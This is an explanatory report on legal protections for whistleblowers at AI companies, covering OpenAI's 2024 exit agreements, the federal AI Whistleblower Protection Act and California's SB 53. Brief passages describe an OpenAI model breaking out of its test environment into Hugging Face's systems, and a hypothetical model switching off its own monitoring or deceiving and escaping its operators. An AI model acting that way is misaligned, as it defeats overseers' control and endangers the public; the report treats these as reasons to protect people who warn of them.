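# Whistleblower protections for employees of AI companies: what they cover, suits for retaliation, and the evidence on hiring

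## How whistleblower law works and why AI employees asked for more of it

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger through approved channels. In the United States, they are exceptions to at-will employment, the default rule that either side may end a job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. A company can fire an engineer because it lost a contract, because her manager dislikes her, or without giving a reason. By default, it can also fire her for telling a regulator what she saw at work. She can sue only if a statute or a court-made rule forbids firing her for that reason.

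Whistleblower laws forbid employers from retaliating against employees who make certain reports, called protected disclosures. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, threats and blacklisting. The core example in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, is an employee who notices that his employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. If the company could fire him for it, fewer people would come forward, and LawAI thinks the public's interest in enforcing the law justifies a small limit on freedom of contract.

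Real cases stray from that example. The person reporting may be a contractor, the conduct may be dangerous but legal, or the report may have gone to a newspaper. Every whistleblower law therefore has to answer four questions:

- Who has protection? Employees nearly always do, contractors and former employees only under some laws.
- For reporting what? Some laws cover only breaches of law, while others also cover dangers that break no law. Many ask for a reasonable belief, meaning that a person with the reporter's knowledge could think the report true, even if it proves mistaken.
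- To whom? The usual recipients are a government agency or someone inside the company. Reports to the press are on much weaker ground.
- With what remedy? Typically the worker sues the employer or files a complaint with an agency, and can win money or the old job back.

An employee with accurate evidence of a serious danger can lose all protection by taking it to the wrong recipient.

### The American patchwork

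Federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies through separate statutes for particular industries and subjects, and no general statute covers them all. The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects railroad workers who report safety violations, and the Food Safety Modernization Act gives similar protection to workers in food processing and transport. The Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers across industries to retaliate against workers who complain to the federal workplace safety agency. AI development has no such statute, though a bill introduced in May 2025 would create one.

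State law provides some of the missing protection. Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models are based in California, and LawAI regards section 1102.5 of that state's Labor Code as the most important protection their employees have. It covers public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, whether to a government agency or to someone inside the company. It also bars employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports. California added rules specific to AI in a 2025 law, SB 53.

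Where no statute applies, the public-policy exception may still protect a worker. Courts in many states have held that an employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, and firing someone for reporting a crime often qualifies. But the exception varies by state and depends on how a court interprets the facts. LawAI notes that even with a lawyer's help, an employee often cannot tell before reporting whether it will apply.

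### OpenAI's exit agreements

Few people outside employment law took an interest in how whistleblower law applied to AI companies until May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave to departing staff. Her report, which Willison (2024) quotes, said the agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

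In its leaked exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" their vested equity units. An employee who signed got nothing else in return, and she gave up her legal claims against the company, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing so far as the law let her waive them. She also promised never to make a disparaging statement calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". If she broke these promises, OpenAI could claim damages, take back the equity and recover its legal fees.

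The release allowed the departing employee to give information to any state or federal agency and to take part in its investigations, though press accounts tended not to mention this. She gave up the right to criticize the company publicly and any money an agency might recover on her behalf. But another paragraph barred her from disclosing confidential information without written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer, and it contained no exception for regulators. A lawyer could probably reconcile the two clauses, but an engineer about to leave the company might not be willing to rely on that.

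She might not have had 60 days to think about it either. In *OpenAI Fallout*, Mowshowitz (2024) reviewed further documents published by Vox and found that OpenAI gave people seven days to sign, although it extended the deadline when they objected.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He told the New York Times, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million; TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts it at about $2 million. In an online discussion started by the forum user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. On the lower figure, losing it would have left them with around $300,000. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on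 joining still limited what he could disclose.

OpenAI retreated within days of the Vox report. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Business Insider reported that Vox then published incorporation papers from April 2023 that Altman had signed. According to Mowshowitz, those papers contained the clawback terms, though Altman may have signed them without reading them. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised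 not to disparage them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

### Why a doubtful contract still silences people

OpenAI might well have lost if it had tried to enforce these terms. Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce non-disclosure agreements against genuine whistleblowers. Contract law was another obstacle. A lawyer argued in the forum thread *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* that one side cannot add new terms to a bargain without giving something new in return, and that the employees had already earned their equity. He had not seen the contracts and warned that California law might differ.

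None of this is much comfort to an employee deciding whether to speak, because she has to decide before any tribunal rules. Suppose she holds $1.7 million in vested units and thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the forfeiture would stand. Speaking would then cost her $170,000 on average, plus legal fees, and earn her nothing. She could avoid that loss by staying silent. Any benefit from her warning would go mostly to other people.

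She risked losing more than her equity. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* points out that the release did not cap damages, so a critical blog post could in principle have cost her more than everything she owned. Disputes about the release went to private arbitration, and the loser generally had to pay the winner's legal fees.

OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees without going to a tribunal. Employees could sell their units only in tender offers, which the company arranges occasionally. Mowshowitz reports, again from Vox's documents, that when departing employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude them from future sales. An excluded former employee keeps the equity on paper and has to bring the lawsuit herself. In its message of 23 May, the company promised not to cancel units, but Mowshowitz complained that the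 message didn't mention access to sales. He also doubted that it bound the company, since nobody had signed a new agreement.

Vague wording adds to the effect. One participant in the discussion with Kokotajlo reported that people who had signed non-disclosure agreements tended to share almost nothing about the organisation, because they did not want to work out what they could legally say. Another participant, who had signed OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements at least three times, for a month's work and for visits, disagreed and thought signing them was reasonable because they leave people free to discuss what they learn from other sources. He objected much more strongly to non-disparagement agreements, which can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts.

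All this is reasoning from incentives and anecdote, and the only figure cited is weak. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) cites a 2018 survey by the anonymous workplace app Blind, in which over 15% of respondents said a non-disclosure agreement had silenced them. Blind's users are not a random sample of workers, and the figure doesn't show how many of those silenced had anything dangerous or illegal to report. The reasoning seems sound, but nobody appears to have measured how many reports such agreements have stopped at AI companies.

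(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled and should read: "The reasoning is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured how many reports such agreements have stopped at AI companies.")

Bullock and Arnold (2025) make the same argument about the threat of a lawsuit in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI's retreat did not change the law that had let it propose such terms, and any other AI company could still propose them. Bullock and Arnold therefore want a statute declaring that no contract can waive a whistleblower's rights, so that employees don't have to guess whether theirs does.

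### The complaint to the SEC

Securities law already had a rule against contracts of this kind. Rule 21F-17(a) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation. On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair about a formal complaint they had filed. They asked the agency to enforce its rules on such agreements swiftly and aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

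Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who later introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill, wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements and the number of employees who had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). A company spokesperson answered that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May and that its policy protected reports to any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

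The SEC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint, but it still enforces the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a fine against the retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements let former staff take part in SEC investigations but made them give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI's release combined similar terms, though in different wording, which suggests the complaint had some substance. The rule is of limited use for AI safety because it protects communication about securities violations, and a company can build a dangerous model without committing one.

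OpenAI's current policy is more favorable to employees than its earlier documents. The policy, announced in January 2026, prohibits retaliation, offers an anonymous reporting line and confirms the right to report to government agencies (OpenAI, 2026). Employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Some employees wanted more than the removal of a bad clause. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the companies. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

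The signers asked companies to make four commitments. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They should support open criticism, including in public, as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets. And they should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first.

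That last demand goes well beyond what American law protects. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret if they do so in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover an employee who gives the same material to a newspaper.

The letter's signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This is too broad a description of American law as a whole, because some sectoral statutes protect reports of hazards that break no rule, but it was accurate for California's main statute, section 1102.5. LawAI gives the example of a company whose own tests show that a model, after a little manipulation, can give extremely effective help to someone trying to make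 a bioweapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a safety tester tells the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect her job unless she can point to a law or regulation that the release violated.

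## The case for protecting reports of danger, and the federal bill

Supporters of broad protection expect that AI workers will often have evidence of a danger but no broken law to report, like the tester in LawAI's bioweapon example. Bullock and Arnold argued for broad protection in 2025 partly because the people who helped create a model are often the only ones who know enough about it to see its risks. A government could also learn about these risks by requiring safety tests before release, outside audits or accident reports. But the United States required almost none of these when Bullock and Arnold wrote, and they thought that was unlikely to change soon. A few states have since passed rules for the largest developers.

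Bullock and Arnold also don't expect better regulation to make whistleblowers unnecessary. Securities trading is closely regulated, yet the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its award programme began in 2012. The comparison is imperfect because the SEC pays for tips about broken rules, while the proposals for AI offer no reward and would also cover dangers that break no rule.

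Their other argument is that law falls behind new technology. When the music-sharing service Napster started in 1999, it wasn't clear whether its practices were illegal. By the time courts had settled the question, other services had appeared with slightly different technology, and lower courts found those legal until the Supreme Court reversed them in 2005. Laws that protect only reports of illegal conduct often soften this problem by requiring only a reasonable belief that someone broke the law, but that doesn't help an employee who knows that no rule exists.

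Bullock and Arnold give an example close to LawAI's, in which a company's model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, and the company releases it with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public. If a disaster followed, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits. But an employee who takes the results to a government agency before any disaster cannot tell whether she is reporting a crime, so she doesn't know whether the company can legally fire her for it.

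Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, apply the same reasoning to an incident in July 2026. An OpenAI model broke out of the environment in which the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an OpenAI employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act would not have protected them, because it covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" only when they come from government employees. Sayidali and her co-authors also want Congress to act before a catastrophe. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis.

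Supporters also think protection would burden companies very little. Bullock and Arnold point out that a company complies by not retaliating and remains free to build and sell what it likes. They do not address critics' worry that such a law would make companies more cautious about whom they hire or slower to dismiss people.

Senator Grassley argues that Congress needs insiders to follow a fast-moving industry, calling whistleblowers "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace" in a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave national security as another reason in a statement published by the Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2025). The supporters listed by the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley include consumer, labour and AI safety groups, and the National Whistleblower Center runs a campaign urging people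 to write to their senators.

### What the bill covers

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would forbid an employer to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against someone for "any lawful act" in giving certain people information about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

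An AI security vulnerability is any failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. That term means a system whose performance, complexity or autonomy matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time. The employee does not have to show that a theft occurred, that the lapse broke a law, or that a theft would endanger the public.

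The bill's definition of "AI violation" has two parts. One is any violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI. The bill sets no minimum size for the company or the model and covers any employer engaged in commerce, so this part applies to many employers that don't develop AI. For example, it would protect a bank employee who reports that her employer's AI lending software breaks federal discrimination law.

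Supporters care most about the other part, which covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law was broken. The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the law for government employees, so courts already have decisions to draw on. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, when it might occur and how serious it would be.

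The bill protects reports of both vulnerabilities and violations if the employee's belief is reasonable. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, by Luskin, describes the requirement as good faith, but under the bill's text a sincere belief must also be reasonable.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". A company that barred a former employee from a share sale because she had written to a senator would probably break this rule, although the bill doesn't mention equity.

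Under the bill, an employee may report to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she may tell her supervisor or a colleague who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or deal with the problem. The bill also protects people who testify or assist in official investigations. It does not protect reports to journalists or campaign groups. It also does not designate an agency to receive warnings about AI or require any agency to act on them, so a fully protected employee may still struggle to find an official who understands her report.

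No contract, policy or condition of employment may waive or alter these rights. An employee can file a complaint with the Department of Labor and later take it to court, and no agreement can force her into arbitration first. Under this clause, the release OpenAI gave departing staff in 2024 could not have ended their right to sue for retaliation under the bill. The release could still have stopped them from criticising the company in public, because the bill gives them no right to do that.

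### Three reports under the bill

In the easiest case, an engineer discovers that dozens of contractors can copy the weights of her company's newest model (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run it) without leaving a record. She tells her manager, who ignores her, and then tells a member of Congress. If the model is near the state of the art, the lapse is an AI security vulnerability, and she has protection for both reports. If the model is two years old and newer ones have overtaken it, she has to show that she reasonably believed the lapse broke federal law or posed a substantial and specific danger.

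The definition is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only lapses that could let a person acquire the technology. It would not have covered a warning that OpenAI's test environment could not contain its model. An employee who gave that warning would have had to rely on the danger standard and argue that a model loose on the internet endangered public safety or national security.

Suppose a safety tester finds that a model, after an hour of persuasion, gives a user with little training strong help in making a nerve agent. The company adds a filter that she can defeat in minutes and releases the model. The danger is substantial because the possible harm is mass death, and specific because she can identify the model, the method and the test results. She also has good grounds to think the company failed to respond appropriately. The bill would very probably protect her if she told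 a federal agency, even though the company may have broken no law.

Her position would be weaker if she reported sooner. Suppose she tells her manager on the day of the test, before anyone has decided what to do, and the manager fires her for making trouble. Read literally, the bill protects reports about a *failure* to respond, and the company has not yet failed to respond. A court might well protect her anyway, perhaps by treating the firing itself as the failure. But the wording leaves it unclear whether the bill covers early internal warnings, the kind that companies say they want.

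The third report comes from a researcher who thinks that a system his company plans to build in two years could deceive its operators and escape their control. He has a theoretical argument but no experiments. He may be right, but he would struggle to show that the danger is specific, and he can only guess how likely it is and when it would arise. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill to leave out "highly speculative future harms". He would have a much better chance of protection if he could attach logs showing that the company's current model had switched off its own monitoring during tests, because he would then be reporting something that had happened. Some of the gravest worries about AI are still forecasts, and the bill is much less suited to people who report forecasts than to people with test results.

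### The words "lawful act"

The phrase "any lawful act" may leave reports that contain trade secrets unprotected, and the definitions do not solve this problem. To show that a danger is specific, an employee usually needs details such as test results, prompts that defeat the safeguards or a description of the security system, all of which the company may regard as trade secrets. If it fires her for passing them to an agency, it can argue that the bill doesn't protect her act because she broke trade secret law.

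A confidentiality agreement alone probably would not support this argument, since no contract can change the rights in the bill. An argument based on trade secret law is harder to answer, because that law binds the tester in the nerve agent case whether or not she signed anything. She may have no violation of law to report, so the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets might not cover her, even though the bill is meant for situations like hers.

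A judge could reply that Congress would be unlikely to protect reports of danger but leave people no lawful way to make them. That seems the better reading, but the bill does not define a lawful act, so an employee would be relying on a court to agree. In the meantime, she can lower the risk by reporting inside the company first, or by describing the danger to an official without handing over files. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger.

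### What supporters want to change

In July 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, published a list of proposed amendments. In their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that Congress should pass the bill, preferably in a stronger form.

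Gitau and colleagues would start by deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. They say that no other federal whistleblower law contains these words, and the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. They fear that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic measure. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief on both points. Still, if the words were deleted, the parties would not have to argue in every case about whether a filter or a safety plan was adequate. The deletion would also protect a tester who reports a danger on the day of the test, before the company has had time to respond.

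Another amendment would protect reports of breaches of state AI law. California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have passed or considered laws on AI safety, disclosure or discrimination, while Congress has passed little. As the bill stands, a researcher who reports that her employer is ignoring California's safety rules has federal protection only if she can also describe a federal violation, a security vulnerability or a substantial and specific danger. She might not need federal protection in California, where section 1102.5 already covers reports of breaches of state law. The amendment would matter more to an employee in a state with weak whistleblower laws, or to a contractor whom state law doesn't cover.

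Gitau and colleagues also want to protect outside evaluators, the researchers at independent organisations who test models before release. These researchers may discover that a company has reported only its favourable results or has designed a test to make a model look less capable. The bill gives them partial protection. If an evaluator goes to a federal agency and her own organisation fires her, she can bring a claim against it, because the bill doesn't require that her employer committed the violation. But if the AI company retaliates by cutting off her access to its models, she has no claim against it, because it isn't her employer. The bill also doesn't protect her if she takes her concern to the AI company's own safety team, because it recognises only her own employer's internal channels.

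The amendment would cover anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Gitau and colleagues cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to warn against narrow definitions. The Department of Labor dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, and Congress widened the law in 2010. Sayidali and colleagues would also cover unpaid academics and independent researchers who test models without an invitation. Retaliation against these researchers is harder to define, because a company may have good reasons to suspend an account used to attack its product.

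The boldest proposal would protect disclosure to the public. An employee could go to the press if she had reported through official channels and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable time. She could also do so if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that an official report would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Disclosures of classified information would not be protected. Gitau and colleagues concede that American law has no precedent for letting employees go straight to the public, though other countries protect this in some circumstances. They present the proposal as an alternative to heavier regulation, one that would leave companies free to innovate and let their staff raise the alarm if something went wrong.

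Supporters of the bill disagree about whether to protect only reports of danger made to officials or people inside the company. Bullock and Arnold think this limit is sensible, since a broader law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to competitors. The exception for futility, meant as a last resort, seems the riskiest part of the amendment. No federal agency has clear responsibility for the dangers of AI, so almost any employee could argue that an official report would achieve nothing, and employees could easily turn to the exception first.

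Some contracts frighten people into silence. The bill makes them unenforceable against someone who has made a protected report, but it does not punish a company for writing them. It would have done little for Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his equity by refusing to sign an agreement, not by reporting anything. To address such contracts, Gitau and colleagues want a ban on impeding or discouraging reports, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

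Many staff at leading AI companies hold H-1B or other visas that depend on an employer's sponsorship, so losing the job can also mean leaving the country. The amendments would treat withdrawing sponsorship because of a report as retaliation. They would also let the employee stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her case continued. Other proposals would protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, or who help a colleague report. The rest concern proof and remedies, and include fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue.

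### Where the bill stands

As of December 2026 the bill is not law and does not appear to have left committee. BillTrack50 (2025) lists its last action as referral to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed no further action as of June 2026. Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, has joined as the seventh Senate sponsor. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, which went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

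In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because both parties supported it and the industry had offered no substantial resistance. It evidently did not get a vote. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment adds contractors, but the original bill already covers them. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December.

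### Would federal law override the states?

Some members of Congress want a single national standard for AI developers that would override state rules, which is called preemption. In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower groups sent a letter supporting the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and opposing preemption. These positions are consistent because state protections are already in force and the federal bill isn't, so overriding those protections without enacting the bill would leave employees worse off. Preemption could also remove state safety duties and so reduce the number of violations that an employee can report.

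Obernolte introduced the House version of the whistleblower bill, and Bullock and Arnold describe him as the driving force behind a 2025 attempt to preempt state AI laws. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which combined whistleblower protections with preemption of state AI laws.

The draft's whistleblower section copies most of Grassley's bill, including its coverage of contractors and its ban on waivers. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, and it drops the danger standard and the category of security vulnerabilities. These omissions may matter less than they seem to, because the same draft would require large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework covering the security of model weights, so weak security could itself become a federal violation.

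A cross-reference in the draft might also restore the danger standard. The draft protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law for government employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers. A court could read this as describing the kinds of information AI workers may report, which would let them report dangers without having to show that the company had failed to respond. Or it could read the cross-reference as covering only disclosures that law already protects, which would add almost nothing for employees of private companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law, which supports the narrower reading.

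The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), this could preempt three state laws on frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* disagrees, at least about the Illinois law. DLA Piper's reading fits the text better, because the draft's definition of development includes safety evaluations and release decisions. The draft expressly exempts state laws of general application and common-law remedies, so section 1102.5 and the public-policy exception would survive. It is less clear whether the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 would. They are part of a statute about AI development, but they regulate how a company treats its staff, and the draft does not establish which of these facts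 determines whether they are preempted.

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill drawn from the same framework. It contains no protection for whistleblowers, and the press release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), does not explain the omission. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

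The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53 as one of this clause's targets. But a ban on retaliation is not one of these duties, so SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive even if its other main duties did not.

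Employees may need those rules if the FRONTIER Act passes. It would create a confidential channel through which a developer "or member of the public" could tell the Department of Commerce about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model. Officials would have to review every report from a developer, but could choose whether to review one from the public. An engineer could use the channel to report an incident that her company had hidden. If the company found out and fired her, the Act would not help her, and her case would depend mainly on her state's law.

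## The case for narrow protection, and California's law

Most of the leading AI companies have their main offices in California, so California law applies to many of their engineers. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, gives reports of danger less protection than Grassley's bill would. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between 2 and 5 September, the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, made or accepted amendments that limited the new protection to employees with safety responsibilities, as Jason Winshell reported for the San Francisco Public Press. Wiener later said he couldn't recall the details, and his office would not name the people and organisations involved.

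### Why limit protection at all

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the limits. He told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would increase the number who "might take advantage of this in an unfair way." He said the companies worried about their trade secrets and did not want whistleblowers to draw them into disputes. The article gives no example of such abuse.

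A stronger argument than Gandhi's is that courts can more easily judge reports of lawbreaking, where they can compare the facts with the law's text, than reports of danger, where they have to assess a forecast. Sincere forecasts of disaster are common at AI companies. If every one counted as a protected disclosure, an employee who expected to lose her job for poor work could gain protection by writing one down, and officials would receive more warnings than they could examine. A high threshold requires employees to specify the model, the kind of harm and its rough scale. Restricting protection to staff who assess such risks for a living should also produce better-informed reports. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) acknowledges this benefit in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, although it criticises the restriction.

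But an employee's job doesn't reliably indicate how good her evidence is. An engineer who works on servers may discover that dozens of contractors can copy a model's weights, and she may have better proof of it than anyone on the safety team.

Secrecy is the second reason for limits. What AI companies know is among their most valuable assets. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to reveal their training data, it called such data "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Safety reports can also contain dangerous details, such as prompts that make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. If an employee gives such information to an official in confidence, the government learns of the danger without the information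 reaching competitors or terrorists.

*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recommended a secure government hotline or office to receive reports. Companies would face less risk of leaks, and employees could be more confident that someone would use their information. This is a good argument for limiting who may receive a report. It does little to justify limits on who may report or on what subject, because a contractor who speaks to the Attorney General in confidence reveals no more to competitors than an employee would. Bullock and Arnold therefore wanted both confidential channels and a broad danger standard.

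The last reason is political, since a modest law in force protects a safety researcher better than a generous bill that is vetoed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have protected contractors, advisers and board members who reported any risk of serious harm. A year later he signed the narrower SB 53. But SB 1047 also contained safety duties that the industry fought hard, so the veto doesn't prove that broad whistleblower rules would have kept SB 53 from becoming law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the governor's own expert panel, favoured covering contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The best evidence for the political argument is that opponents of SB 53 objected strongly to the whistleblower rules in its early drafts.

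### The federal immunity for trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives some protection to an employee who reports in confidence. She is immune from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. If she sues her employer for retaliation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, provided that any filing containing it is under seal.

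The immunity extends to contractors and consultants. Employers must mention it in any agreement with a worker that covers confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can still sue that worker under the Act, but cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees.

The Act leaves large gaps. It doesn't stop the company from firing her, since it only removes liability for the disclosure. It doesn't excuse her if she broke into files she had no right to open. It refers to liability under trade secret law, so a company might still try to sue her for breach of contract. It doesn't cover disclosures to the press, campaign groups or independent researchers. It also doesn't cover reports of a danger when she suspects no violation of law, like the tester's in LawAI's bioweapon example.

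SB 53 narrowed that last gap by creating new duties for AI companies. An employee who reports a suspected breach of one of these duties is reporting a suspected violation of law, so the federal immunity applies.

### Section 1102.5 and the new duties

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments, normally every quarter. All frontier developers must publish a report before they release a new model, and must tell the same office about a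 critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Breaching any of these duties violates state law, so California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee who reports a breach with reasonable cause. A receptionist who reports that her company hid a critical safety incident has the same protection as the head of safety.

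The tester is better off too. If her company has promised in its framework not to release a model that can help build a bioweapon unless the safeguards work, releasing one without working safeguards may breach the framework, which would give her a violation to report. But her protection depends on how much the company chose to promise. Bullock and Arnold raised a similar problem when the California expert panel's draft seemed to suggest protecting reports of danger only if the company had broken its own policies. They warned that such a rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 reduces the problem by making a framework compulsory, but companies can still write one so vague that it is hard to breach.

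Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, think the state could help by using its power to specify what companies' risk assessments must contain. Detailed requirements would shift some of the burden of reporting danger from individual employees to the companies.

### Section 1107.1 and reports of danger

The new section 1107.1 protects reports of danger even when the company has broken no law, but only if they come from a covered employee. The two sections compare as follows.

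| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | All | Frontier developers |
| Who has protection | Every employee | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Subject of the report | Any violation of law, including SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
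| Recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| State of belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |

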